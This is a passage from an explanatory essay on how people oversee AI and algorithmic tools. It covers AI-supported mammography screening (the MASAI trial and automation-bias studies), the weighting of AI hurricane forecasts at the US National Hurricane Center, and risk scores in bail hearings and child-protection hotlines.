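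The second reading finds few extra cancers for the work it takes. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) cites a meta-analysis that put the gain at 0.44 cancers per 1,000 women, or one for roughly every 2,300 extra readings. Many countries are short of breast radiologists. Double reading also misses some cancers that doctors diagnose before the next scheduled screening. These interval cancers tend to have a worse prognosis, and in 20–30% of them the previous mammogram showed highly suspicious signs.

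The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) tested whether an AI score could determine which mammograms need a second radiologist.

### How the trial worked

The trial ran at four screening sites in southwest Sweden between April 2021 and December 2022. After each woman's mammogram, a computer randomly assigned her to ordinary double reading or AI-supported reading. The women and the staff who took the images did not know which group each woman was in, but the radiologists did. In the ordinary group, the second radiologist could see the first one's assessment, as is normal in the region.

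In the AI group, a commercial system called Transpara first gave each examination a score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists always saw the score. For scores of 8 and above, the system also marked suspicious areas, but radiologists read the images before turning the marks on. They had instructions to recall women in the top 1% of scores unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. They always made the final decision, and they could take difficult cases to a consensus meeting. The 0.8% of examinations that the AI failed to score got ordinary double reading. Only radiologists with more than two years' experience could read alone.

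Lång and colleagues published an interim safety analysis of the first 80,000 women. The table shows where radiologists found cancers in the AI group.

| AI score | Examinations | Radiologists per examination | Cancers found | Examinations per cancer found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | 1 | 6 | about 5,000 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | 1 | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | 2,875 | 2 | 208 | 14 |

This is selective review, except that a low AI score removes only the second reader. If a second radiologist would have found a tenth more cancers among examinations that scored 1 to 9, that would be about four more cancers for almost 37,000 extra readings. The true number could be higher if a low score makes the first radiologist less careful.

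Radiologists made 46,345 readings in the AI group and 83,231 in the ordinary group, a reduction of 44.3%. Nobody measured the time saved, but it was probably less than 44%, because the examinations that still got two readings were the most suspicious and are likely to take longer to read.

### Results after two years

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results for 105,915 women. The raw counts in the table come from ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026).

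| | AI-supported reading | Ordinary double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial mainly tested whether AI-supported reading would leave too many interval cancers. Because the method reduced radiologists' work, the researchers decided in advance to tolerate up to 20% more of these cancers than with ordinary reading. This is a non-inferiority test, which checks whether a new method is worse than the old one by more than a set margin. The AI group's rate of interval cancers was 0.88 times the ordinary group's, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.65 to 1.18. The upper end of that interval is below the limit of 1.20, so AI-supported reading passed the test.

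The 12% difference is not evidence that AI-supported reading is better, because the same interval runs from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. Superiority would require the whole interval to lie below 1, the ratio that means no difference. If the two methods were equally good, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 41% of the time. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives the absolute difference as 0.21 fewer interval cancers per 1,000 women screened, with a range from 0.70 fewer to 0.28 more. If the true reduction is 12%, a trial would need almost 600,000 women in each group to have an 80% chance of confirming it.

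Some accounts of the trial overlook that the reduction in later diagnoses was not statistically significant. The ecancer article states that AI-supported mammography reduces later diagnoses by 12%, and a radiologist quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026) calls the reduction clinically relevant. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a paper by an expert panel, correctly describes it as nonsignificant. The AI group also had fewer interval cancers of aggressive subtypes (43 against 59), but Gommers and colleagues present this difference only as a description. If the methods were equally good, a gap of that size would appear by chance more than one time in ten.

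The evidence for higher sensitivity is stronger (p = 0.031). Sensitivity counts interval cancers as missed, but it can rise even if their number doesn't fall. If the AI group had found its 338 cancers at screening but still had 93 interval cancers, its sensitivity would have been 78.4%, which accounts for most of the rise from 73.8% to 80.5%. Finding more cancers at screening therefore doesn't prove that women avoided a later diagnosis within two years. Some of the extra cancers might have been found at the next screening, and some might never have caused harm.

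In the interim analysis, the AI group had 60 cancers in situ, meaning cancers that had not spread into surrounding tissue, compared with 38 in the ordinary group. Lång and colleagues raised the possibility of overdiagnosis, since some of these cancers never become dangerous. The full trial is more reassuring because most of the additional cancers were small invasive ones that had not reached the lymph nodes, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. Later screening rounds should show whether finding them early reduces the number of advanced cancers.

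Non-inferiority is enough to make the method attractive to a programme that is short of radiologists, because it saves so much reading. There is less evidence to support adopting it in a programme that has plenty of radiologists and wants fewer interval cancers.

### Radiologists given wrong suggestions

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, tested what radiologists do when an AI is wrong. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale that guides what doctors do next. Each mammogram came with a rating that an AI had supposedly suggested. The first ten suggestions were right, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

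| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* reports that the very experienced radiologists, who had worked for more than 15 years on average, got fewer than half of the cases right where the AI's suggestion was misleading. Inexperienced radiologists were especially likely to follow a suggestion that was too high. All 50 mammograms came with a suggestion, so the experiment does not show how well the same radiologists would have done without one. A wrong category doesn't always lead to a wrong decision, because some neighbouring categories call for the same next step.

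A newer experiment, reported in *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), does include a comparison without AI. Ten readers from the British screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, assessed 60 cases on their own and then, six weeks later, with a real AI system. On cancers that the AI had missed, their median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. An AI can therefore mislead readers as much by marking nothing as by suggesting a wrong answer.

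However, on healthy women whom the AI had wrongly flagged, readers unexpectedly raised fewer false alarms with AI than without it, which increased specificity from 21% to 39%. They were therefore less inclined to recall women in both sets of cases, even where the AI had marked something suspicious. Every reader worked without AI first, so part of the fall in sensitivity may come from this general shift.

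AI support can also direct radiologists' attention to the right place. In an eye-tracking experiment described in HealthDay's *AI Support Improves Breast Cancer Detection Accuracy in Mammography*, 12 radiologists read mammograms from 150 women, half of whom had cancer. The radiologists detected cancer more accurately with AI. They also spent more time looking at suspicious areas and less on the rest of the breast, according to *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025). *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* found that some trainee radiologists changed a rating because the AI had drawn their attention to something they had overlooked, and others because they trusted the AI more than their own first judgement.

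### Why the trial and the experiments are compatible

Dratsch and colleagues made 30% of the suggestions in their main set wrong. In the British experiment, the AI was wrong on 28 of the 60 cases because the researchers deliberately included many of its failures. In ordinary screening, fewer than one woman in a hundred has a cancer that the AI could miss, and most of those cancers get a high score. Earlier studies of the version used in MASAI found that 87–90% of cancers detected at screening scored 10, though only 45% of interval cancers did.

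The same radiologists can do better with AI in a trial and worse with it in an experiment. For example, suppose they find 74% of cancers without AI, while with AI they find 88% of the cancers it highlights but only 39% of those it misses.

If the AI misses 15% of cancers, the radiologists find 0.85 × 88% + 0.15 × 39%, or about 81% of the total. The AI helps overall, although its misses badly mislead them. If researchers assemble a test in which the AI misses half the cancers, the same radiologists find only about 64%, and the AI appears harmful. The break-even miss rate is about 29%. These figures are only illustrative, since MASAI did not measure how its radiologists responded to the AI's errors.

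MASAI also used AI differently from the study by Dratsch and colleagues, who gave radiologists a finished answer that they could simply accept. In MASAI, the score indicated how suspicious an examination was, and the radiologist had to look at the images before seeing any marks. The score also concentrated the second readings on a small group in which about one woman in 14 had cancer.

Lång and colleagues intended to "take advantage of the bias introduced by AI". They expected that radiologists who knew cancer was unlikely would recall fewer healthy women, and that those who knew it was more likely would miss fewer cancers. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* also notes that sorting examinations by risk may subconsciously change how readily a radiologist recalls someone. This shift is useful if the scores are accurate, but it makes a radiologist more likely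 to miss a cancer that gets a low score, such as 2.

MASAI measured the combined effect of sorting, scores, marks and radiologists. It doesn't show how much each part contributed, and it doesn't rule out automation bias. Lång and colleagues argue that harmful bias seemed absent because false positives did not increase. But that would only reveal too much trust in high scores. Radiologists who trust low scores too much would miss cancers without recalling more healthy women. Those missed cancers would appear among the interval cancers, where the trial's confidence interval is wide. Lång and colleagues also warn that reliance on the AI could grow over time if studies keep finding it safe.

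### Leaving some mammograms to AI alone

In the interim analysis, three-quarters of the examinations in the AI group scored 1 to 7. Radiologists read each of these once and found six cancers. At the 50 readings an hour that Lång and colleagues assume, this took about 100 hours of reading per cancer found, compared with about four hours for scores of 8 and 9. Leaving the examinations that scored 1 to 7 unread would have removed roughly two-thirds of the AI group's readings but missed up to six of the 244 cancers found at screening.

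In the AITIC study in Córdoba, Spain, the same version of the AI classified low-risk examinations as normal on its own, and two radiologists with AI support read the rest. The study's record in ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Artificial Intelligence in Breast Cancer Screening Programs (AITIC)* describes human reading only for scores above 7. Allegretto (2026), in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*, reports the results for 31,301 women. Compared with ordinary double reading, radiologists' workload fell by 63.6%, and detection rose from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women. The recall rate also rose, from 4.8% to 5.5%, so the programme recalled about seven more women for each additional cancer it found.

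These averages combine two types of imaging. Detection and recalls both rose with ordinary digital mammography but stayed about the same with tomosynthesis, which builds a three-dimensional image. A higher detection rate means that the procedure found more additional cancers than it newly missed, but only follow-up for interval cancers can show how many it missed in the unread examinations.

Evidence from Norway is more tentative because the researchers applied the AI to old examinations. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (2026) discusses their proposal to have the AI read every examination first and send only the high-risk ones to a radiologist. On 30,724 tomosynthesis examinations, this would have cut human reading by about 70% and missed 2.7% of the cancers that screening had found. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* reviews studies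 of automatic clearance, in which the share of examinations without human reading ranged from 20% to 70%.

MASAI cannot show whether it is safe to have the AI read examinations alone, because at least one radiologist read every examination in the trial. Gommers told ecancer that the results do not support replacing healthcare professionals. Radiologists also found six cancers in examinations that the AI had given low scores. Whether 100 hours of a specialist's time per cancer is too much depends on what else that specialist could do, such as examining women who have already been recalled.

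Other programmes keep a radiologist on every examination but use the AI differently. Sweden's ScreenTrustCAD study replaced one of the two readers with AI and reported finding 4% more cancers with 4% fewer recalls. *AI Replaces Second Mammogram Readers in UK Trial* (Yesil, 2026) describes a British trial with 700,000 women that is now testing the same replacement.

In *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026), radiologists in Aberdeen read 10,889 examinations as usual, without seeing the AI's results. Human readers then reviewed the 1,345 cases that only the AI had flagged and recalled 55 women, 11 of whom had cancer. Because the readers had already recorded their own decisions, the AI could not lower their sensitivity in the first reading, but the extra review increased the reading workload by about 6%.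 The researchers calculated that the workload would instead fall by up to 31% if the AI also served as the second reader whenever its result matched the first radiologist's decision not to recall. This figure comes from a simulation, which cannot show how radiologists would behave if they knew that the AI was the only other reader.

Results from routine use are also encouraging. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that cancer detection in Denmark rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 with AI, while false positives fell from 2.39% to 1.63%. In Germany, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* covered 463,094 women and found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 with AI, compared with 5.7 without it, at a similar recall rate. Neither study assigned women at random, so differences between the groups may explain part of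 these gains.

### New scanners, populations and software

Many Swedish regions have begun to introduce AI-supported screening. Lång told Lund University that this is fairly easy, since in principle a region only has to integrate the software into its IT systems. Even if installation is that simple, MASAI's result may not hold in those regions, because the trial used one AI version and one manufacturer's scanner, and the radiologists all worked at a single unit. Most of the radiologists were experienced, and the researchers did not record race or ethnicity.

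A British study of Google's mammography AI shows how much local conditions can matter. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, first tested the system on old mammograms from 115,973 women. The AI would have recalled 6.3% of women screened on one scanner model and 10.9% of those screened on a newer model from the same manufacturer.

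They then ran the AI at 12 London sites without letting it affect care. They had chosen the recall threshold using images from 2016, but the live test took place in 2023. The AI would have recalled 11.3% of women at one screening service and 12.3% at the other, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human reader. After about two weeks the researchers adjusted the threshold, and the AI's rates fell to 6.7% and 10%. The AI still ranked cancers above healthy cases as well as it had on the old images, so the problem was the calibration of the threshold.

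In the Swedish procedure, a similar rise in scores would send more mammograms to two radiologists and waste some of their time. A fall in scores would be more dangerous. Mammograms showing cancer that should have scored 10 would go to only one radiologist, along with a reassuringly low score. Under the Córdoba procedure, some would not go to a radiologist at all.

Before it starts, a clinic can check for both problems by running the AI on its own past mammograms. It can first count how many examinations get each score. Transpara's calibration was meant to give about 10% of examinations a score of 10, but in MASAI only 7% got one. The clinic can then check how the AI scores known cancers. If 176 of 200 past screen-detected cancers score 10, the rate is 88% (95% confidence interval about 83% to 92%), in line with earlier studies. The clinic should also include past interval cancers, because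 a test using only screen-detected cancers leaves out those that radiologists missed.

The AI needs to be checked separately in different populations, though small groups often have too few cancers for a clear answer. Kelly and colleagues found no notable overall differences by age, ethnicity or deprivation, but their results for women of mixed ethnicity and for those in the most deprived areas were inconclusive. Some women may also fall outside the AI's intended use. In Aberdeen, the system could not read about 10% of examinations. Clinics therefore need enough radiologists to double-read such examinations as usual.

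The Aberdeen researchers paused hardware and software changes to the scanners during their study because earlier work had shown that they might affect the AI. Even so, the AI flagged 14.6% of examinations, compared with 13.0% in an earlier study at the same site. A scanner software update before the study may have caused the increase. The supplier had recommended recalibration, but the team lacked the time and approvals.

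Lång and colleagues planned to store the MASAI mammograms so that researchers could run new versions of the AI on them and compare its scores with the known outcomes. This is much faster than another trial, but it cannot show how radiologists would respond to the new scores and marks. A large change in what radiologists see therefore calls for a new test with radiologists. A clinic whose readers have less experience than those in Malmö also needs a new test, particularly if they will read alone.

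After the launch, a clinic would be slow to detect a problem from its cancer counts. A clinic that screens 20,000 women a year and finds 6.4 cancers per 1,000 would expect 128 cancers. A 10% drop in detection would mean about 13 fewer, little more than the normal random yearly variation. A change in the share of examinations at each score would show up much sooner. With 400 examinations a week, a clinic would expect about 28 scores of 10 at MASAI's rate, and a jump to 56 would stand out within a week. A sudden fall in the number of 10s would matter more, and the clinic should return to double reading until it knows why the scores have changed.

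## Hurricane forecasting, where models are weighted by past error

The US National Hurricane Center (NHC) uses its record of past errors to decide how much to trust each of its computer models, which have included AI systems since 2025. It finds out within five days how far off a forecast was, whereas a cancer screening programme may wait two years to find out whether a patient whose mammogram looked normal already had cancer.

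### From many models to one forecast

The NHC issues a forecast every six hours while a tropical storm or hurricane is active. Each forecast gives the storm's track (where its centre will be) and intensity (its highest sustained wind speed) at eight times, from 12 hours to five days ahead.

Forecasters use several kinds of model. Dynamical models run on supercomputers and solve the equations that govern the atmosphere. Statistical models extrapolate from the behaviour of past storms. AI models learn from decades of weather data how one state of the atmosphere develops into the next. An ensemble is one model run many times with small variations, while a consensus combines the forecasts of different models.

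Many models finish running too late for the forecast they are meant to inform. At 3 p.m., the NHC publishes its forecast based on noon conditions, but the noon run of the main US global model isn't ready until about 4 p.m. Forecasters therefore take the 6 a.m. run and shift it to match the storm's observed position and strength at noon.

A specialist then studies the models and writes the official forecast. According to the National Hurricane Center's *NHC Track and Intensity Models*, this forecast reflects the forecaster's experience as well as all the available model output. A person therefore decides every forecast, but does so by weighing many competing predictions rather than checking a single output for errors.

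### Scoring every forecast

After each season, NHC staff compare every forecast with the "best track", their final reconstruction of each storm's path and strength. Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026), in *National Hurricane Center Forecast Verification Report*, did this for 240 Atlantic and 298 eastern Pacific forecasts from 2025. When they compare models, they use only the times when every model produced a forecast, because otherwise a model could look good just because it produced no forecast on the hardest days.

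Some seasons are harder to predict than others, so the NHC also calculates skill, the percentage by which a forecast's error is smaller than that of a simple baseline:

skill = 100 × (baseline error − forecast error) / baseline error

The baseline uses little more than the storm's recent behaviour and the typical behaviour of past storms. In the Atlantic, the official five-day intensity error averaged 13.6 knots in 2020–2024 and 20.4 knots in 2025 (a knot is 1.85 km/h). The baseline's error rose more, from 19.9 to 37.8 knots, so the official forecast's skill, the percentage by which its error is smaller than the baseline's, improved from 32% to 46%.

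Few organisations that use AI get feedback as good as hurricane forecasters do. Outcomes arrive within days and number in the hundreds each season, and the National Hurricane Center (NHC) publishes its individual forecast errors back to 1970. An evacuation order doesn't change where a hurricane goes, so staff can score a forecast whatever officials did in response. The NHC's own specialists draw the best track, the path used to score forecasts, but when they smooth it they shift a storm's position by only 5–10 miles (8–16 km), which matters little when three-day errors exceed 100 km. A more serious limitation is that the 240 Atlantic forecasts cover only 13 named storms, so they are far from independent tests.

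### Turning past errors into weights

Suppose two models forecast how far west a storm will be in three days. Neither is biased, and their past errors have standard deviations of 60 km and 90 km. If the errors are independent, the most accurate weighted average gives each model a weight proportional to 1/σ², the inverse of its variance:

w₁ = (1/σ₁²) / (1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²)

The weights are 0.69 and 0.31, and the combined error is 1/√(1/60² + 1/90²), or about 50 km. The combined forecast is more accurate than the better model alone because the two models' errors partly cancel.

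Errors cancel less when models tend to be wrong in the same direction. If their errors have a correlation of ρ, the best weight for the first model is

w₁ = (σ₂² − ρσ₁σ₂) / (σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂)

With a correlation of 0.5, the weights become 0.86 and 0.14 and the combined error is about 59 km, so including the second model barely reduces the error. The table shows the error for different choices of weights.

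| Weights | Error if independent | Error if correlation is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Better model alone | 60 km | 60 km |
| 0.50 and 0.50 | 54 km | 65 km |
| 0.69 and 0.31 | 50 km | 60 km |
| 0.86 and 0.14 | 53 km | 59 km |

Weighting the models equally reduces the forecast error if their errors are independent but increases it if they are correlated. A less accurate model can also be the more useful addition. Under the formula, adding a second model with an error of 60 km lowers the error only to about 58 km if its errors have a correlation of 0.9 with the first model's, whereas adding the independent model with an error of 90 km lowers it to 50 km.

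The NHC's corrected consensus, called HCCA, applies the same idea to about a dozen models. It derives unequal weights from a set of training forecasts (Simon, Penny and colleagues, 2018, *A Description of the Real-Time HFIP Corrected Consensus Approach (HCCA)*). For tracks in 2015, the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts' main model and the average of a US ensemble got the largest weights. HCCA also tries to correct each model's biases before averaging. For instance, if a model's forecasts fall 20 km too far north on average, HCCA should shift them 20 km south.

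The European Centre's AI model predicts hurricane tracks well but severely underestimates intensity. *AIFS-TC* (Allen, Bruinsma and colleagues, 2026) introduces a simple correction that makes the model's intensity forecasts competitive with the best in operational use. Without this correction, forecasters should rely on the model's track forecasts but largely ignore its wind speeds.

Weights based on past errors are estimates, and with a short record they can perform worse than equal weights. HCCA was the best consensus for Atlantic tracks in 2025, but over 2023–2025 a simple average of several models did about as well, and slightly better at longer lead times.

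### DeepMind's model in 2025 and 2026

Google DeepMind, Google's AI research company, trained its cyclone model on global weather data and records of nearly 5,000 storms. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* (Alet, Andersson and colleagues, 2026) describes how the team used storms from 2022 to settle the model's design, then tested it on later ones. For each test year, they retrained the model using only data from before that year. In 2023–2024, its average five-day track error was 230 km, compared with 370 km for the European Centre's ensemble of dynamical forecasts. Its three-day intensity error was 3.75 knots lower than that of a specialised US hurricane model. On average, it matched the accuracy of leading models while forecasting at least a day further ahead.

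Several NHC staff were co-authors of that paper, so outside tests are useful. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau and Renard, 2026) found that DeepMind's model gave better probabilistic location forecasts than the European ensemble for 90% of the storms evaluated from 2025. It also found remaining weaknesses in intensity forecasts and in how well AI ensembles represent uncertainty.

The NHC began relying on the model in stages. Wallace Hogsett, its science and operations officer, says in WLRN's *How AI technology is impacting hurricane forecasting* (2026) that staff tested AI tools thoroughly before using them for any operational decision. Forecasters began consulting the tools in late June 2025, and in 2026 the NHC added DeepMind's model to some of its consensus forecasts, according to The Straits Times' *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots*.

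The table gives average errors for 2025 from the NHC's verification report, with track errors converted to kilometres. It leaves out the season's first few storms, for which DeepMind's forecasts were not available.

| | Official forecast | DeepMind | HCCA | Number of forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantic track, 1 day | 58 km | 49 km | 58 km | 170 |
| Atlantic track, 3 days | 151 km | 123 km | 162 km | 103 |
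| Atlantic track, 5 days | 312 km | 321 km | 301 km | 59 |
| Eastern Pacific track, 3 days | 97 km | 84 km | 106 km | 87 |
| Eastern Pacific track, 5 days | 207 km | 162 km | 225 km | 49 |
| Atlantic intensity, 3 days | 14.6 knots | 14.6 knots | 17.7 knots | 104 |
| Atlantic intensity, 5 days | 20.4 knots | 21.9 knots | 21.3 knots | 59 |
| Eastern Pacific intensity, 3 days | 10.5 knots | 12.9 knots | 11.3 knots | 87 |
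| Eastern Pacific intensity, 5 days | 14.2 knots | 16.7 knots | 14.1 knots | 49 |

Cangialosi and colleagues describe DeepMind's advantage over the official Atlantic track forecast as slight. At three days, the model's skill was only about five percentage points higher (77% against 72%), but this amounts to an 18% smaller error. The model did less well against the official forecast on intensity. According to the NHC's figures, it was more accurate at only three of the eight lead times in the Atlantic and at none in the eastern Pacific, although Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026) credits it with beating the official forecast at most Atlantic lead times.

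Hurricane specialist Michael Lowry reports the 2026 results up to 6 September in Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026). Across the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific, DeepMind's track errors were up to 30% smaller than the official forecast's at five days. Its intensity forecasts were about as accurate as the official ones, and HCCA's were the most accurate.

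The NHC's simple consensus may still give DeepMind's model too little weight for track. In June 2026 the model was one of six equally weighted members, so it counted for about 17% when all six were available, and it was not among HCCA's listed inputs. In the 2025 Atlantic season, its average three-day track error was 123 km, compared with 183 km for the simple consensus, which did not yet include it. With these averages standing in for standard deviations, the formula gives the model a weight of 69% when combined with that consensus if their errors are independent, and 85% if the errors have a correlation of 0.5.

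Alet and colleagues fitted the weights to storms from 2022 and got 75% for latitude and 89% for longitude, but only 42% for intensity. On later storms, the weighted combination had 28% less track error on average than the older consensus, and 6% less intensity error. The team used the same weights for all lead times because they had seen signs that a more flexible fit would pick up noise in such a small dataset.

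### When a storm strengthens suddenly

Rapid intensification is an increase in wind speed of at least 30 knots within 24 hours, and it can leave people on the coast with too little time to evacuate. The Atlantic had 23 episodes in 2025, more than usual. If a model predicted 14 of them, its true detection rate could be anywhere from about 41% to 78%.

Averaging models is also a poor way to predict rapid intensification. Suppose two of six models predict that a storm will strengthen by 40 knots and the other four predict 10 knots. The average is 20 knots, which is below the threshold and matches none of the predictions. In the NHC's comparison for 2023–2025, the official forecasts detected more cases than any individual model or consensus forecast, though DeepMind's model ran live only in 2025.

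With an ensemble, forecasters can instead estimate the probability of rapid intensification from the share of runs that show it. Alet and colleagues scored models by dividing the number of correct predictions by the total of correct predictions, misses and false alarms. DeepMind's ensemble scored 0.5, compared with just under 0.3 for leading models. A score of 0.5 could mean 14 correct predictions, six misses and eight false alarms.

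Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026) reports an increase from 50 runs per storm in 2025 to 1,000 in 2026, partly to capture such rare events. An outcome with a 1% chance has about a 60% probability of appearing in none of 50 runs, but it will almost certainly appear in at least one of 1,000. The extra runs matter most to people who should act even on a small risk because a missed warning would seriously harm them.

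Kieu (2026) argues in *Why AI has trouble predicting the fury of hurricane intensity* that AI lacks sufficiently detailed data on these events. Direct observations are sparse over the open ocean, and computer simulations contain errors. DeepMind's results suggest that coarse weather data contain more information about intensity than scientists had thought, but a score of 0.5 still leaves many misses and false alarms. Hurricane Polo was an extreme example of the problem, strengthening from a tropical storm to Category 5, the highest category, in 24 hours in September 2026.

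*The best hurricane forecasts of 2025 came from an AI model* (Freedman, 2025) reports that in October 2025, DeepMind's model made forecasters unusually confident that Hurricane Melissa would intensify rapidly before hitting Jamaica. The official forecast gave nearly three days' notice of a Category 5 landfall. According to Reinhart's *2025 Hurricane Season Summary & Challenges*, the official forecast's intensity errors were smaller than those of every model up to four days ahead. So the forecasters used the AI's prediction and improved on it. But both Hogsett and DeepMind warn against judging a model by one storm.

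### What forecasters still add

The NHC's model guide still says that official forecasts have smaller errors on average than any individual model. The 2025 and 2026 results no longer support this for track forecasts. Forecasters would have been more accurate at most lead times by copying DeepMind's track, although at the start of 2025 they had no season of live results to justify doing so.

Part of the gap may come from keeping the official forecast consistent. Dan Brown, the NHC's operations chief, told The Straits Times that individual models can "wildly flip" from one run to the next. Forecasters change the official track gradually until they are sure that a shift is real, because officials cannot easily reverse an evacuation. As Hurricane Lowell approached Hawaii in 2026, DeepMind's model had the smallest average track error but jumped around much more than the official forecast. James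 Franklin, a former NHC branch chief, thought the official forecast had settled on the right track sooner. Average error doesn't measure this steadiness, and it can't show how much of the gap comes from deliberate smoothing and how much from giving the best model too little weight.

Brown also points out that an algorithm doesn't examine live aircraft and satellite data to work out a storm's current structure. Forecasters can arrange to get more data. When Hurricanes Humberto and Imelda were close together in 2025, the NHC had a research jet fly around both storms on one mission for the first time. The extra observations went into the models, so forecasters' work can improve the model forecasts that they later compare with their own.

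Meteorologists also don't know why an AI model is right or wrong. In KJZZ's *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (2026), the hurricane researcher Brian McNoldy says this makes them "a little uncomfortable". A good record justifies giving the model a large weight even if nobody can explain its forecasts, but it is weaker evidence of how the model will handle a storm unlike those in the record. Forecasters have some protection if they also use models with different kinds of error and notice when the models disagree.

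Hogsett argues that experts must evaluate new tools, make sense of the mass of information and communicate a coherent message about the risks. In the presentation *What the Models Do and What they Don't Do*, Cangialosi showed DeepMind's forecast for Melissa and asked whether it was enough information to make decisions from. It often isn't enough to decide on an evacuation, because officials also need to know about storm surge, the rise in sea level caused by a storm. Alet and colleagues leave predicting storm surge to future work.

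## Risk scores in bail hearings and child protection

Some courts and child protection agencies give officials a statistical score that estimates how likely a defendant is to offend again or a child is to need protection. The official may override the score, but it is hard to tell whether overrides help, because the decision often makes it impossible to check the prediction. If a judge keeps a defendant in jail, nobody finds out whether that person would have offended after release.

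Bail records show how defendants behave only if they are released, a limitation researchers call the selective labels problem. Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants and police later arrest 12 of them for new offences. Those 12 releases are visible errors. Some of the 20 defendants in jail would have stayed out of trouble, but nobody can count them. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied 62 bail judges to find what share did worse than an algorithm at predicting misconduct. Depending on whether they assumed the best or the worst about the jailed defendants, the share could be anywhere from 0% to 98%. Narrowing that range requires estimating what those defendants would have done.

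### Wrong scores at a child abuse hotline

In August 2016, Allegheny County in Pennsylvania introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool for its child protection call workers, who take reports of possible abuse or neglect and decide which ones the county will investigate. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) explains how the tool turns county records into a score. One model estimates the probability that the county will later remove a child from home, and another the probability that someone will report the child again. The tool converts each probability into a number from 1 to 20 and shows the worker the highest number for any child in the report. If a child's score for removal is 18 or more, the worker needs a supervisor's approval to close the report without an investigation.

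Some time after the launch, database queries were found to have been returning zeros for some facts, so a family's record could look emptier than it was. Most displayed scores were still correct or nearly so, but some were far off. Giving call workers wrong scores on purpose would be unethical, so the fault offered a rare chance to see how professionals respond to them in real cases. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores and compared them with what the workers had seen and done.

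| Reports | Share investigated |
|---|---|
| Displayed score of 11–15 that was too low | almost 60% |
| Displayed score of 11–15 that was correct or too high | about 30% |
| All reports displayed as needing approval to close | 66% |
| Reports wrongly displayed as needing approval to close | 57% |

The workers clearly did not just follow the scores. When a score in the 11–15 range was too low, they investigated about twice as often as for other reports in that range. They were worse at spotting scores that were too high. Except in the highest range, they did not investigate reports with inflated scores clearly less often than reports with similar but correct scores. They investigated more than half of the reports that the tool wrongly placed in the approval group, compared with about 45% of reports overall. These errors matter too, because an investigation can burden a family that has done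 nothing wrong.

Workers could resist wrong scores because they had heard the caller's account and could open the county's records, where the family's history was still correct. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed, and workers hired later may lack that skill. The tool displayed only the score, not the facts behind it. De-Arteaga and colleagues think displaying those facts might have exposed the fault, but might also have discouraged workers from looking at the original records.

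After the launch, workers investigated 71% of the reports that belonged in the approval group, up from 58% before, which suggests that the tool changed decisions. Yet they investigated these reports about equally often whatever score they saw, even when the displayed removal score was more than 12 points too low. The displayed score may therefore explain only part of the rise. Having a tool at all may have led workers to study the records more closely, but the data cannot confirm this.

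The recalculated score is also an imperfect standard, since it is only what the algorithm would have estimated without the fault. As a further check, the researchers compared outcomes among investigated reports with displayed scores of 11–15. The county went on to provide services in more than half of those whose displayed score was too low, but in only 15% of the others. This supports the workers' judgement about the reports they investigated, but the comparison excludes those they closed, some of which may have involved children in danger.

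In a follow-up, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova call these decisions "corrective overrides" and again find that workers were less likely to follow the tool when its score was wrong. For *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (2026), Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues analysed transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found that caseworkers disregarded mid-range scores and paid attention to extreme ones. If this is typical, an error that moves a family's score from 9 to 12 may do little harm, while one that moves it from 12 to 19 could change the decision. An agency that tests such a tool should therefore examine its accuracy at the extremes especially closely.

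### A trial of the judge, the score and both together

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is a scoring formula for the first court hearing after an arrest. It uses nine factors covering age and criminal history, but not race or gender. It rates the risks of a missed court date and a new offence on six-level scales, and flags a risk of violence. In Dane County, Wisconsin, a second formula turns these scores into a recommendation. The judge can impose cash bail, which the defendant must deposit to go free, or grant a signature bond, which requires no deposit.

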